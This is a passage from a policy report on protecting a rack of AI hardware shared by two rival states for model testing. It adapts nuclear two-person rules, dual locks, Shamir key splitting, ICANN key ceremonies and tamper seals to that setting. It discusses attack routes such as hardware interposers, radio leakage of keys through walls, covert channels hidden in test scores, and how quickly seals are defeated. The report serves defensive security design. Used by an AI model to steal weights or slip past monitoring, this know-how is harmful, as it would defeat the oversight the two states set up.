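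All of this assumes a single employer. The official who judges the escort can read the escort's files, talk to their supervisor and take them off the job the same day. The U.S. Air Force makes the commander solely accountable for deciding who is fit for duty. Under the U.S. Air Force's regional supplement *Air Force Nuclear Weapons Surety Program* (2023), reports of two-person violations at American bases in Europe go to the wing commander, who must have them investigated promptly.

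The two-person rule also assumes a single legal system. The 2013 instruction warned military personnel that breaking the rule was an offence under Article 92 of the Uniform Code of Military Justice, the American military's criminal law. The original March 2020 text of the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Nuclear Weapons Surety Program* (2020) included the same warning. The 2022 version of the rule omits it, but compliance is still mandatory and everyone on the team still answers to American authorities.

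The rule's most basic assumption is that both people are loyal to the same state. The U.S. Department of Defense defines reliability partly as "unquestioned loyalty and allegiance to the United States". Even an excellent officer from a rival state would fail this test by definition, as would every American if the rival used an equivalent one. This kind of vetting looks for people who might betray their own government, but at a shared rack each state has more to fear from the other state's employees who faithfully follow their government's orders.

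### Foreign nationals on American teams

The Air Force allows some foreigners to join its two-person teams at bases in allied countries where an American unit has custody of the weapons. The 2013 version of this provision let foreign nationals take part and required the host nation to run an equivalent reliability programme. The current instruction makes the condition more explicit, allowing foreign nationals to join a team if the host nation supplies people who are subject to such a programme. The regional supplement for Europe, last revised in March 2024, reprints this wording.

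The American reliability manual gives Pentagon officials a matching duty to ensure that NATO partners whose personnel have access to US nuclear weapons run a national equivalent of the American programme. Those personnel do not have access to American nuclear command-and-control systems.

This is the closest the Air Force's rules come to an opposing pair. Two governments each vouch for their own people, who then guard the same object together, so the members of a two-person team need not share a nationality or a vetting office. But the arrangement strongly favours the United States, which owns the weapons and keeps custody of them until an authorised release. Even when an allied pilot has sole authority to vouch for people at an aircraft, an American custodian must be present in the area immediately around the weapons. American monitors also inspect the allies' tamper-seal programmes every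 month. The United States takes these precautions with allies who share its war plans, so a rival's assurance that it has vetted its own escorts should carry very little weight.

### What two rivals could borrow

Several parts of the Air Force rule would suit the shared rack almost as they stand:

- Each escort must be able to recognise a wrong act in the particular job under way.
- An opportunity to tamper counts as a violation without proof of tampering. Attacks such as Battering RAM, which may leave no trace, make this more important for a server than for many mechanical parts.
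- A technician who does not qualify as an escort enters only for a specific job, after a briefing, with a complete opposing pair.
- Guards at the door do not count towards the pair inside, whichever state or third party employs them.
- Protection can begin before the hardware goes into use, which for the rack means the day of delivery.

Other parts need new wording, because the Air Force wrote them for people on the same side:

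- The Air Force counts people, but rivals would have to count states. Two qualified engineers from the owner state could be alone with the rack and satisfy the American text, while the testing state had no observer at all. The allowance for a third person who steps out of sight has the same flaw. It should apply only if the people left at the rack include a competent observer from each state.
- A visiting technician may upset the balance. If the technician and one escort come from the same state, the other escort has to watch two potential adversaries at once. The states could choose a technician from a third country or give the outnumbered side a second escort.
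- "Momentary" needs a limit agreed beforehand. Connecting a cable to a service port takes seconds, so near an open server there may be no harmless gap in observation. The Air Force can leave this judgement to its own supervisors, but a state whose employee was alone at the rack would have an obvious interest in calling the gap harmless.
- The emergency exception would have to say who can declare an emergency and what happens to the rack afterwards. Otherwise the host could empty the room with a fire alarm and then cite the exception.
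- Fresh verification after a lapse cannot restore everything, because no inspection of the server will show whether somebody has already copied a key.
- Both states would need to write the training and the test together, and each would want to examine the other's escorts. An incompetent escort endangers the state that sent them, while a test that is too demanding could let one side reject every escort the other proposes.

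Three foundations of the American system have no real counterpart between rivals:

- Shared screening. Each state can vet its own escorts, but it will hardly open their medical, police and intelligence files to the other. Nor would the files answer the main question, which is what orders the escort has received.
- Shared discipline. An American who breaks the rule answers to American authorities. An escort who breaks it on instructions from home may earn a promotion, and if they have diplomatic immunity the host may be able to do little more than expel them. The penalty has to fall on the state, for example through the loss of a test result or of access to the site.
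- One commander. Nobody stands above both escorts with the power to suspend either of them, decide whether a gap in observation was harmless or order the work to continue. A joint commission could take on some of these tasks, but only with powers that both governments had granted in advance and were still willing to respect during a dispute.

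## Drawing the no-lone zone and writing the maintenance procedure

Two states that want to apply a two-person rule to an AI rack must first agree where the no-lone zone begins, what counts as access and when a technician may open a server. Data-centre operators already have rules on some of this, but they wrote them for sites with a single owner.

### Two-person rules in data centres

In June 2013, after newspapers began publishing secret files that the contractor Edward Snowden had copied from the US National Security Agency (NSA), the agency's director, Keith Alexander, told Congress that the NSA would introduce a two-person rule for system administrators. Administrators can often reach other people's files from a desk, so the second person has to understand commands on a screen, whereas the second person at the AI rack would have to understand cables and circuit boards.

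*Dual Authorization for Physical Access* (2026), from the Secure Controls Framework's catalogue of security measures, requires two authorised people with separate cards, keys or PINs to enter a highly sensitive area such as a high-security cage. It controls entry but does not require both people to stay, so one could leave while the other works alone.

Interest in guarding AI models grew in 2024, when the research organisation RAND published *Securing AI Model Weights*. RAND warned that adequate protection would need far more investment than companies were on course to make. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* reproduces RAND's list of attack routes. The physical routes include direct access to sensitive machines, planted portable devices, armed break-in and military takeover.

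The term Security Level 5 (SL5) comes from the RAND report and is now also the name of a draft standard. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit that works with security staff from AI companies, wants those companies to be able to withstand the most capable states by 2028 or 2029. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker equivalent to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion. At a shared rack, each state would have agreed to admit an opponent of roughly that strength.

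Under the draft, machines that can reach protected models must be kept in a hardened area called the "Red Zone". Only people with the highest of five clearance levels may enter it unescorted, and two authorised people must be present at all times. Everyone else, including suppliers' technicians, must be escorted continuously by someone with the top clearance, and the company must log everything they do. The SL5 Task Force's *Security Architecture Overview*, part of a web edition updated in June 2026, keeps the two-person requirement, but the task force has changed its text on vetting. According to its *Personnel Screening*, a company can either rely on government investigators, which gives the strongest assurance, or use the task force's own clearance levels.

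Anyone who adapts this text for a shared rack should clarify two points. The drafters presumably mean that two people must be present whenever anyone is inside, but "at all times" literally requires two people even when the room would otherwise be empty. It is also unclear whether one escort is enough for a visiting technician. Rival states would want two, one from each side.

### Where the boundary runs

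The no-lone zone has to include every place from which a lone person could do harm. A designer can start at the processor, move outwards and ask at each barrier what someone outside it could still reach.

The server case is the smallest candidate for the no-lone zone, but it is too small because the service ports and usually the drives are on the outside. Someone could connect a cable or pull out a drive without entering the zone.

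The no-lone zone could be limited to the locked cabinet that holds the evaluation hardware. Hardly anyone would need to go inside, and two people could see the whole cabinet if one stood at the front and the other at the back. But a person could then be alone right outside the doors, with time to tamper with the lock or with the cables and pipes that leave the cabinet.

A wire cage adds a metre or two of distance, and guards can see through it. It does not stop a thin tool or most radio signals, and in commercial data centres it often stands in a hall full of other customers' machines.

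Making the zone a whole room keeps out people who work on neighbouring equipment. It also makes violations easy to judge, because anyone alone in the room has broken the rule, whatever they were doing. The floor, ceiling and air ducts need as much attention as the door. Thiergart and colleagues require a continuous barrier on all sides, no windows unless safety codes demand them, motion sensors inside, and two interlocking doors at every entrance so that nobody can slip in behind someone else. They also want guards to respond to an alarm within five or 15 minutes, depending on how the site stores its secrets. Both times are far too slow to stop someone who needs only seconds at a service port, so an alarm can't replace the escorts.

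The largest sensible zone is the whole building, including the power and cooling equipment and every route to the rack. Baker and colleagues suggest checking the building for hidden rooms and piping during construction, as nuclear inspectors do. But a no-lone zone this large would require a pair of escorts for every cleaner and plumber. The escorts would mostly watch people who never go near the rack, and people would probably learn to ignore the rule because trivial violations would be frequent.

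Large data centres face a similar choice, according to *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the non-profit where Cankaya works. Smaller enclosures let fewer chips communicate with each other unmonitored, but enclosing each rack separately costs more than enclosing a group. MIRI's example design encloses eight racks together. The SL5 Task Force still lists as an open question whether the most sensitive machines need separation by rack, room or building. The cost argument for larger enclosures is much weaker at a site with only one rack.

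The best no-lone zone is probably a small room containing only the rack. Equipment that needs regular attention, such as cooling pumps, can stand outside, so technicians seldom need to enter. The cabinet inside the room stays under dual control, and ordinary guards can look after the rest of the building. CENELEC's *EN 50600-2-5* (2021), the European standard for the physical security of data centres, sorts rooms into protection classes, which would give the two states familiar terms for the floor plan.

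### Signals that cross the wall

A boundary that keeps people out may still let signals through. MIRI cites an experiment that used ordinary computer memory as a radio transmitter and sent 100,000 bits per second through a 15-centimetre concrete wall. At that rate, leaking a model with a trillion one-byte weights would take about two and a half years, but leaking a 256-bit key would take less than a hundredth of a second.

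MIRI thinks metal enclosures, jamming and sensors could affordably reduce such leaks to a few thousand bits per second. At 5,000 bits per second, the same model would take about 50 years to leak, but the key would still take only a twentieth of a second, and 1,000 test questions of 500 characters each would take 13 minutes. Shielding of this quality would therefore protect the owner state's weights much better than the testing state's questions.

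Thiergart and colleagues set a stricter target for machines that process protected models. The cabinets holding these machines must weaken signals by 100 decibels, a factor of ten billion in power, over a wide range of frequencies. *Data Center Security Standards for AI*, from the American think tank FAI, concludes that current standards rarely recommend sufficient controls on such emissions outside classified sites.

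Power cables and water pipes can carry signals too. Household adapters send several megabits per second through mains wiring. The states would need filters where these lines cross the wall. The filters belong inside the no-lone zone, because a lone electrician could bypass them if they were in the corridor.

### Access, tasks and tools

People can have access to the rack without entering the room, for example by logging in to the service controller from another building or by being alone with a spare part before it is installed. The rules should count both as access. They should also cover work on the filters and the handling of parts removed from the rack.

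The easiest way to deal with remote access is to remove it. If the service controller has no connection outside the room, an administrator has to come to the rack, where the escorts can watch. Commands that must come from outside could follow the SL5 draft, which requires two people to approve sensitive operations and, for operations on weights, at least one of them to hold the top clearance. Rival states would instead want one approval from each side.

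The list of permitted tasks should be short. It might allow inspecting the rack according to an agreed plan and replacing a cable, drive, memory module, power supply or whole server. It should exclude soldering and open-ended fault-finding inside a server. Thiergart and colleagues apply a similar principle to software by banning interactive programming on the machines that hold weights and requiring all code to be tested and approved beforehand. A technician who finds an unexpected problem would close the server and submit a new request.

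The SL5 draft bans wireless devices from the Red Zone, and the same ban would make sense around the rack. The ban needs a procedure for hearing aids and medical implants, many of which contain radios. Screwdrivers and torches can come from a jointly purchased set that never leaves the room.

Tools that contain processors are harder to accept. Cankaya proposes that each state distrust any chip it did not make itself, even after an inspection. A diagnostic laptop is therefore especially risky, since it can both read from a server and write to it. If the states need one, it should stay in the room until they destroy it, as should anything else that can store data. To record the work, each state could install its own fixed camera and keep the recordings on site.

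### When the machine must be off

Anyone who opens the cabinet can reach its drives and service ports. The two states should therefore end the test and erase the temporary keys before anyone unlocks the cabinet, even to replace a fan that the manufacturer allows customers to change while the machine is running. This rule would be very expensive for a commercial operator, but it causes little delay at a test rack because reloading a terabyte of weights over a ten-gigabit connection takes less than 15 minutes.

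Before anyone opens a server, they also have to unplug it, because the service controller usually keeps running when the server is only switched off. Memory chips hold their contents for a short time after losing power, and for longer when they are cold. The encryption should make these contents useless, but waiting a few minutes takes little effort. Drives keep data indefinitely, so the simplest precaution is to load the weights straight into memory and never store them on a drive in the rack.

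An erased server is still worth attacking, because an interposer fitted during a repair can become active the next time the server starts. Erasure protects the data the server held before the repair, but protecting secrets loaded afterwards depends on inspecting the server before it is closed.

### Separate rooms instead of shared watching

Baker and colleagues describe "trusted clusters", in which the two sides have separate duties and so do not both have to watch the same person's work. The verifying side, here the testing state, supplies, guards and operates the chips. The other side, here the owner state, controls the outer room and everything that leaves it. Its staff block cables and radio waves, which may require a large Faraday cage, a metal enclosure that keeps signals in. They also search people for storage devices on the way out and supervise the operators to make sure the screens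 show only what they should.

The owner state then no longer needs an escort who can recognise a strange component inside a server. An engineer from the testing state could open the machine and even read the weights, and the owner state would lose nothing as long as the weights stayed in the room, because nobody can memorise a trillion numbers. A determined person could memorise a 256-bit key written as 64 characters, but the key would help only someone who already had an encrypted copy of the model. The owner state should therefore carry the weights in on a drive and never send them over a network whose traffic its rival could record.

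Information could also leak through the test report. A report of five whole-number scores from 0 to 100 can hide at most about 33 bits, so leaking a key would take eight reports. Baker and colleagues recommend that the owner state check the content of what leaves, as well as the amount, wherever it knows what the result should look like.

The arrangement protects the owner state's weights and the testing state's confidence in the result, because each state's own people guard what it cares about most. But the owner state could still be falsely accused. The testing state controls the machine and could invent a bad score without anyone in the outer room being able to tell. An opposing pair at a jointly approved rack protects better against that.

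Supervision also conflicts with keeping the test questions secret. If the owner state's staff can see the operators' screens, the screens must show only the progress of the test. The testing state can't take back chips that have held the weights, so it has to accept that the owner state will keep or destroy expensive hardware.

Baker and colleagues acknowledge that bribery could defeat the outer room, but note that a state already runs this risk in its own data centres. The comparison is fair for the guards at the exit but less reassuring about the people inside, because an ordinary data centre does not have a rival's engineers working next to the weights.

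Scher and Thiergart call computing infrastructure that both sides trust "a tall order", and nobody has yet built a trusted cluster for rival states. The better design depends mainly on what the owner state fears. If it fears theft most and has little faith in TEEs, separate rooms are better. If it is more worried about invented results, it will prefer a shared rack. It can still add the exit search used with separate rooms, since that search does not depend on who owns the chips.

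### Replacing a failed memory module

Suppose a memory module in one of the shared rack's servers starts producing errors. The procedure below is a sketch for servers with ordinary memory modules in slots. It assumes a technician from a third country, an opposing pair of escorts, a duty engineer from each state in a control room, and a gatekeeper at the door.

| Step | Who acts | Who watches | What they record | What stops the work |
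|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Request | Technician names the server, slot, spare part and tools | Both duty engineers check the error log | Fault history and two approvals | Either engineer refuses |
| 2. Emptying the rack | Duty engineers end the test and erase the temporary keys | Each state checks from its own screen | Time, and a confirmation from each state | A protected program is still running |
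| 3. Entry | Technician and escorts go through the double doors | Gatekeeper searches them | Names, times and every item carried | An undeclared device or a missing escort |
| 4. Isolation | Technician unplugs the server; all three lock the power switch | Escorts | Time and lock numbers | Any light or fan still on |
| 5. Choosing the spare | Escorts draw a module at random from a joint stock | Technician, and the escorts each other | Serial number and photograph | Damaged packaging or an unlisted number |
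| 6. Opening | Technician removes the lid and steps back | Escorts compare the inside with agreed photographs | New photographs | Any difference that nobody can explain |
| 7. Exchange | Technician announces each movement and swaps the modules | Both escorts follow the technician's hands | Video and both serial numbers | Either escort says "stop" or loses sight of the hands |
| 8. Closing | Technician counts the tools and refits the lid | Escorts inspect the inside first | Photographs, tool count and new seal numbers | A missing tool or an extra part |
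| 9. Restart | All three remove their locks; duty engineers start the empty server | Engineers from each state check separately | Attestation, processor identities and memory test | An unexpected hash, identity or amount of memory |
| 10. Disposal | Technician destroys the old module on site | Both escorts | Its serial number and the time | The number does not match step 7 |
| 11. Sign-off | An official from each state signs | Each reads the full record | Signatures and any gaps in observation | Either official refuses |

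The request needs more scrutiny than it would get in an ordinary data centre, because a host that controls the machine's software could fake a fault as a pretext for opening a server. Duty engineers should look for errors that began well before anyone proposed a repair, and ask why if the same slot keeps failing. They also need to be patient with real faults. Cankaya notes that engineers cannot tell from a technical anomaly whether sabotage, a software error or a stray cosmic ray caused it, and that an agreement would soon collapse if one side treated every bug as cheating. If the request is refused at step 1, the two sides should diagnose the problem together from outside the room.

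The personal locks at step 4 come from industrial safety. At SLAC, an American physics laboratory, power returns to a machine only when every worker has removed their own lock, which protects them from electric shock. At the rack, the locks would also prevent the technician and one escort from restarting the server while the other was still looking inside.

The spare module could itself hide an attack, so the states should destroy and examine a sample of the stock. MIRI gives a formula for this. If a fraction *p* of the parts are bad and inspectors examine *n* of them, the chance of finding at least one is

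*P* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If a fifth of a large stock were doctored, ten inspections would expose the fraud 89 per cent of the time. The formula assumes that an inspection always finds the flaw, which is optimistic when a state's best engineers have hidden it. A careful attacker would doctor only one part. If that part is one of 20 modules, and inspectors examine ten at random before the escorts draw a spare from the rest, the attacker has a 50 per cent chance of being caught and only a 5 per cent chance of getting the part into the rack.

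Every entry in the record should be detailed enough for someone who was not there. New Zealand's signals intelligence agency, the GCSB, requires a log entry for every visitor to a Top Secret area and says it should contain what an investigator would need later. At the rack, the entry should include how long either escort lost sight of the technician's hands, even if both thought it unimportant at the time. If an alarm empties the room between steps 6 and 8, the record should show that the server was left open and unwatched. The states would then do better to replace that server than to argue over whether someone touched it.

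### Where the observer needs an engineer's eye

A well-briefed guard could carry out much of this procedure, because counting tools, comparing serial numbers and noticing that a third person has left the room require care but no knowledge of electronics.

Steps 6 to 8 are different because the escort has to see whether a memory module is sitting on an interposer, and whether an unfamiliar part reflects a harmless change of supplier or an added component. Photographs help only if they show every part of the board, including those under cables and cooling plates. The escort must also recognise a wrong movement early enough to stop it. The restart will not make up for a poor inspection, because a server with an interposer inside could pass every check at step 9.

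The states can move most of this work out of the room by replacing a faulty server as a sealed unit. The technician would remove the server unopened and insert another that engineers from both sides had already jointly inspected and sealed. The escorts at the rack would check the seal, the serial number and the cables, and make sure nobody connected anything else. If the memory is soldered to the circuit board, the repair would require a larger replacement part anyway.

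The experts still need this knowledge, but they can apply it in a joint workshop, with good light and without the time pressure of an interrupted test. They can X-ray parts and compare them with a known good example, as specialists in counterfeit electronics already do. If they disagree about a component, they can set the server aside and use another.

Replacing whole servers is expensive, because one bad memory module may force the states to discard a server with several AI chips. They have to guard the old server until they destroy it, because its processors still contain permanent secrets, and they have to register the new processors before the replacement can pass attestation. An opposing pair also has to guard spare servers from the day they arrive, so the no-lone zone has to include a storeroom and a workshop.

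If nobody opens servers at the rack, an undeclared device that the workshop missed could stay inside one for years. MIRI notes that opening machines causes downtime but can reveal undeclared hardware. The two states should therefore occasionally pull sealed servers from the rack at random, including ones that have never failed, and take them apart in the workshop.

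## Dual locks, split keys and seals

The rack may go untouched for weeks between repairs, and sealed spare servers may stay in the storeroom for months. Locks, encryption and seals keep working when nobody is watching, while two escorts on guard day and night could get bored, fall ill or doze off. Nuclear forces have long experience with locks and seals, including a case in which two governments each held a key to the same missile.

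### Two keys for one missile

From 1959 to 1963, Britain and the United States jointly controlled 60 Thor nuclear missiles at bases in eastern England. British crews operated the missiles and American officers had custody of the warheads. *The Other Other Missiles of October* (Twigge and Scott, 2000) explains that launch orders would have reached the squadrons through two separate national channels. A British officer's key started the launch sequence and an American officer's key armed the warhead, so neither country could launch an armed missile alone.

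The original plan also kept the warheads away from the missiles. Making the missiles ready would have taken 57 hours with the warheads at a central store, or 24 hours with them at the main missile bases, but it took only 15 minutes with them already fitted. British intelligence expected no more than 24 hours' warning of a heavy Soviet attack, so in May 1960 it was decided to fit the warheads permanently. Christian Herter, the American Secretary of State, had received a blunt objection that if the United States claimed "exclusive custody" of a warhead on an ally's missile because it held one of the two keys, the ally could claim the same because it held the other.

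The two states sharing the rack will be similarly tempted to leave an encrypted copy of the weights in the cabinet, because that is more convenient than bringing them in for every test. But doing so removes a barrier, and security then depends more on the keys.

In 1960 a British launch officer accidentally armed a Thor missile by leaning on the American keyway, and the manufacturer and the US Air Force had to correct the problem on all the missiles. Another launch officer remembered looking for ways round the dual key as "a game we all played", apparently to find weaknesses rather than use them.

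The two vetoes were also unequal. Twigge and Scott think it perhaps not impossible that a British crew could have armed its missiles in a crisis without American consent. They consider it virtually inconceivable that the Americans could have overridden the British veto, because only one American took part in a launch. A key switch controls only the circuit behind it, so the side with more people and more time around the equipment has more chances to bypass it. At the rack, that side is probably the host, even if each state holds one key.

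### Why the United States added codes

American bombs on allied aircraft were less protected than the Thors. In late 1960, members of Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy toured NATO bases with Harold Agnew, a physicist from Los Alamos. At one base they found allied fighter-bombers on alert with American nuclear bombs attached. Agnew later recalled that the only sign of US control was a single young American sentry with a rifle. The bombs were legally in American custody, but the sentry could hardly have stopped several pilots from taking off.

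In June 1962, partly because of the committee's alarm, President Kennedy ordered coded locks, called permissive action links, for American nuclear weapons assigned to NATO. These locks keep a weapon's arming circuit open until someone enters the right code, and the United States kept the codes away from the aircraft. A pilot or thief who had the bomb could therefore no longer use it.

The Thors never had these locks. On weapons that did, the locks did not stop anyone from carrying a bomb away, or stop someone who had obtained the code from using the weapon. A thief with a good workshop and plenty of time might have defeated an early model, or at least recovered the nuclear material.

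Encryption protects weights roughly as the code protected bombs, since a thief who has the drive still lacks the key. It is harder to bypass than the code, because well-encrypted weights have no casing that a workshop could cut open. But the theft of weights is harder to notice than the theft of a bomb, because a thief can copy the encrypted drive and leave the original in place.

### Two locks on the cabinet

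Physical locks are still worth having, because most attacks on the hardware begin with an open cabinet. The US Air Force's surety instruction, *DAFI 91-101* (2020), contains the current two-person rule and also covers critical components that no team is watching. One permitted method is to keep them in a reinforced concrete vault or an approved container, inside a no-lone zone. Every entrance needs two padlocks that no single person can open, or a combination lock with two separate combinations. Motion and door detectors must cover every opening larger than 96 square inches, about the size of a sheet of office paper. The detectors report to a remote room staffed at all times, and the alarm circuits must reveal any tampering with the line.

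Each state would fit its own lock to the rack and keep its keys where the host cannot reach them. If two padlocks form links in one chain, either holder can open the door alone, so the states need a fitting that stays shut until both locks are off. Engineers from both sides should also examine the hinges, the back panel and the floor, since an intruder could bypass the locks by removing a panel held on with ordinary screws. The rack's alarm should sound in a control room of each state.

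A host with power tools can get through any cabinet, but good locks make it likely that the attempt takes minutes, sets off an alarm and leaves damage. Once both holders have opened the locks, only the escorts limit what a technician can do.

### Splitting a key

Cryptographers can divide a key among several holders with a *k*-of-*n* threshold scheme, which splits the key into *n* shares. Any *k* shares are enough to rebuild the key, while fewer than *k* reveal nothing about it. Adi Shamir and George Blakley independently published the first such schemes in 1979.

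The simplest useful case is 2-of-2. Suppose the key is the four-digit number 1234. A computer picks a random number, 8071, as the owner state's share. It then works out which number the testing state needs so that the two shares add up to the key, ignoring anything beyond four digits:

8071 + 3163 = 11234, which gives 1234

The testing state learns nothing from 3163, because every four-digit key is still equally likely. If the key were simply cut in half, a state that held the digits 12 would have only 100 keys to try instead of 10,000. Real keys are far longer, but the same reasoning applies.

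A 2-of-3 scheme still works if one holder loses a share or refuses to help. Shamir's version uses the fact that two points determine a straight line and one point does not. The key is the height at which the line crosses the vertical axis, and the slope is random. Take a key of 42, a slope of 60, and arithmetic that starts again from 0 after 96, much as a clock starts again after 12:

*f*(*x*) = 42 + 60*x* (mod 97)

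The owner state receives *f*(1) = 5, the testing state *f*(2) = 65 and a neutral party *f*(3) = 28. The owner and testing states can together recover the key:

2*f*(1) − *f*(2) = 10 − 65 = −55, which is 42 (mod 97)

The testing state and the neutral party can recover it too:

3*f*(2) − 2*f*(3) = 195 − 56 = 139, which is also 42 (mod 97)

A single share is useless because a line through one point can cross the axis at any height.

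The owner state should refuse a 2-of-3 scheme for its weights, since its rival and the neutral party could decrypt them without it. It also has little need for the spare share, because if someone loses a share in a 2-of-2 scheme, it can encrypt a fresh copy of the model it keeps at home. A 2-of-3 scheme suits secrets that one state might wrongly want to withhold, such as encrypted camera recordings from the room. A state accused of tampering could not stop the other state and the neutral party from watching them.

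### Weights that need two consents

A 2-of-2 scheme could keep the weights encrypted at the site until both states agreed to a test. The owner state would encrypt a copy at home with a random key, split the key, give one share to the testing state, and bring the encrypted copy to the rack. On the day of the test, each state would check the attestation, then send its share directly to the protected program over an encrypted channel. The program would combine the shares, decrypt the weights, run the test, and erase the weights and the key.

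Splitting the key prevents anyone except the owner state from reading the copy of the model at the site. It does not limit what the owner state can do with its model elsewhere, because that state created the key and still knows all of it. The testing state's share gives it a veto over the use of the rack only if the approved software rejects a key entered whole. Otherwise the owner state could start the model there on its own, perhaps to rehearse a test. The same method can protect the test questions, with the two states' roles reversed.

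Either state could also sabotage a test by sending a false share. The program would then produce gibberish, and nobody could tell whose share was wrong. The states can prevent a dispute by recording a hash of each share when the computer creates it, so that the program can check both shares against their hashes before combining them.

During the test, the complete key and the readable weights are inside the machine, where an interposer might capture the key. Some threshold methods never assemble the key, because each holder performs part of the calculation separately. These methods work well for signing documents, but the rack still needs readable weights to run the model. A split key therefore protects the weights before and after a test, but during the test their protection depends on the escorts' earlier inspections.

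### The internet's key ceremonies

A system much like this has operated since 2010. A computer that looks up an internet address by name can check digital signatures to confirm that the answer is genuine. The chain of signatures leads back to a single key for the root zone, the top level of the naming system. ICANN, the non-profit that coordinates internet names, keeps copies of this key in tamper-resistant devices at two sites, in Virginia and California. Its staff and outside volunteers normally meet four times a year, at one of the two sites, to produce the signatures for a coming quarter.

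Each site has seven volunteers from different countries. Each volunteer has the key to a safe-deposit box containing a smart card, and activating a device takes three of the seven cards. The cards and the devices are in separate safes, which different ICANN employees open. Seven other volunteers keep cards for rebuilding the root key from an encrypted backup after a disaster, and five of them would have to take part. Everyone follows a written script and records any departure from it, and cameras stream the ceremony to the public.

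The two states could copy ICANN's script, separate safes and open record of mistakes, but they would have to be more careful with its three-of-seven rule. ICANN's volunteers all want the root key to stay safe, so it hardly matters which three attend. If the states used the same rule for the shared hardware, all three people could come from one state.

In February 2020, the day before an ICANN ceremony in California, staff could not open one of the two safes because its lock had failed. A locksmith had to drill it open, and the ceremony took place a few days late. Internet users did not notice the delay because ICANN had scheduled the ceremony well before the existing signatures expired at the end of March.

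Two months later, the pandemic kept the volunteers at home. Several sent their safe-deposit keys to ICANN in advance and followed the April ceremony by video. ICANN produced nine months of signatures instead of three to postpone the next meeting. For a time, its employees held keys that outsiders normally hold to prevent ICANN from acting alone. That was a sensible compromise among people who trusted each other, but two rivals could not safely improvise something similar.

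### Vetoes and emergency entry

A lock or key that needs both states also lets either of them stop the test. The owner state could withhold its share because it expected a bad result, and blame a technical fault. The testing state could also stall, for instance to delay the release of a model that the owner state had promised not to release before the test. Cryptography cannot fix this, because any spare key that allowed a test without the owner state would also let someone read the weights without it.

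The agreement therefore has to set consequences for delay. It might treat a model as having failed if the owner state misses a deadline, and lift the ban on the model's release if the testing state misses one. Each side would need an allowance for accidental faults such as a jammed safe, and the tests should take place well before any decision that depends on them.

Emergencies are more dangerous, because somebody has to be able to get in quickly. If the host's fire brigade has a master key, the host can open the cabinet alone. It would be safer to have no master key and let firefighters cut the locks, which leaves visible damage. With a gas extinguishing system that works while the cabinet is closed, they would rarely need to.

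Sensors could also erase the keys in the rack's memory whenever the door opens without both states' consent. This would give each side an easy way to ruin a test, but a ruined test does less harm than stolen weights. Erasure would not stop an intruder from adding a device to use in a later test. The US Air Force faces the same uncertainty about tampering when someone has stored a critical component improperly. It withdraws the component's certification unless an investigation positively rules out tampering, rather than merely finding no sign of it.

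### Who stores, fits and checks a seal

A tamper-indicating seal may be a numbered loop of wire through a door handle or a label across a joint. The US Air Force authorises two kinds of wire seal. One has a soft metal body, which a crimping tool stamps with a distinctive mark. The other locks itself permanently and carries a unique number, and its colour is part of the control system.

Most of the rules concern the people who handle seals. In its 2013 instruction, the U.S. Air Force barred those who stored and accounted for seals from fitting them. With these jobs separated, a corrupt technician could break a seal but would have no official replacement. Only two-person teams could fit seals and verify that they remained intact, and they had to check each seal immediately after fitting it.

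The current rules require staff to destroy the marks on soft seals after removal, so that nobody can reuse the seals, and to make training seals look clearly different from real ones. Units may use wire seals only inside no-lone zones, so these seals supplement the protection that two people provide rather than replace it.

At missile launch centres where the maintenance team and the person at the door each know one lock combination, the team also seals the door with a numbered wire loop supplied by the National Security Agency. The team confirms the number with an office elsewhere when it fits the seal, and again when it deliberately breaks it. Nobody may keep unused seals at the site, so the team receives new ones each day. To replace a seal secretly, an attacker would need a copy with the same number or an accomplice in the distant office. This method would suit the rack particularly well,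 and each state could send the numbers of its own seals to its own capital.

The US Air Force sometimes lets a seal replace two-person control, but not for a coded device if an operational code that nobody can overwrite has passed through it, or if no procedure exists for withdrawing its certification. The permanent secrets in a server's processors raise a similar problem, so a seal alone might be enough for a spare power supply but not for a spare server.

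If a team finds a broken seal, it must keep control of the system until the matter is resolved, investigate, and reseal only once it is sure nothing is wrong. A seal broken accidentally during authorised work does not require a mishap report. Rival states should probably drop that exception, because an attacker could also claim to have broken the seal by accident.

### How quickly seals fail

Roger Johnston led a team that tested security devices at two US national laboratories, first Los Alamos and, from 2007, Argonne. In a study from the 1990s, the team examined 94 types of seal, some electronic and many used for important purposes, and defeated all of them with quick, cheap methods. Defeating a seal means opening it and then restoring or replacing it so that it passes the usual inspection.

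Later results covered 244 types of seal. One practised person working alone needed an average of 1.4 minutes to defeat one, and the median was 43 seconds. Half the attacks took no more than 12 minutes to devise, but the average was 2.3 hours. Expensive seals were not reliably better than cheap ones.

The 244 types were not a random sample of the seals in use, and the attackers had practised in good conditions. The averages may understate how well the best seals made for nuclear inspectors resist attack. But a state could spend years learning to defeat a single type, with far more money than Johnston's team had. The defeat times are far shorter than the 45 minutes reported for extracting a key with WireTap, so a typical seal would barely lengthen an attack on the rack.

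Johnston concluded that many seals would perform much better with small changes to their design or use. In particular, inspectors need to know how someone might attack the seal they are checking, and to have handled defeated seals. An escort who only reads the number and tugs the wire will miss a competent attack.

### One seal from each state

Two nuclear inspectorates sometimes work at the same site. In the European Union, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and Euratom check the same nuclear material. In Argentina and Brazil, the IAEA works alongside ABACC, an inspectorate the two countries created in 1991 after years of nuclear rivalry. Each inspectorate may put its own seals on the same container, although the two share some seals to save work.

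For decades, the IAEA's most common seal was a small metal cap with random scratches on the inside, which the nuclear plant's operator never saw. Staff photographed the scratches before the cap was used. An inspector later replaced the cap and took the old one back to Vienna, where colleagues compared it with the photograph.

Each state would want its own seal on the rack. A seal is useful only if an attacker cannot duplicate it, so the state that relies on it should choose it, store the spares and keep the reference photographs. If the testing state relied on the owner state's seals, it would have to trust that its rival had not made two with the same number. With a seal from each side, an attacker working for either government has to defeat at least one seal that government did not supply.

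Each state will also wonder whether the other's seal contains a microphone or a radio. Seals without electronics reduce this worry, and each side could take a few from the other's stock at random and dismantle them. That gives the rival samples to practise on, so the security should come from a random pattern that even the manufacturer cannot reproduce, such as scratches or glitter set in varnish, rather than from a secret design.

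A broken seal does not show who broke it. A state that wanted to end an awkward test could damage its own seal and accuse the other side. If the two escorts inspect and photograph both seals together every day, they can at least establish which day the damage occurred and check the camera recordings from that day.

### Certificates that show who holds a machine

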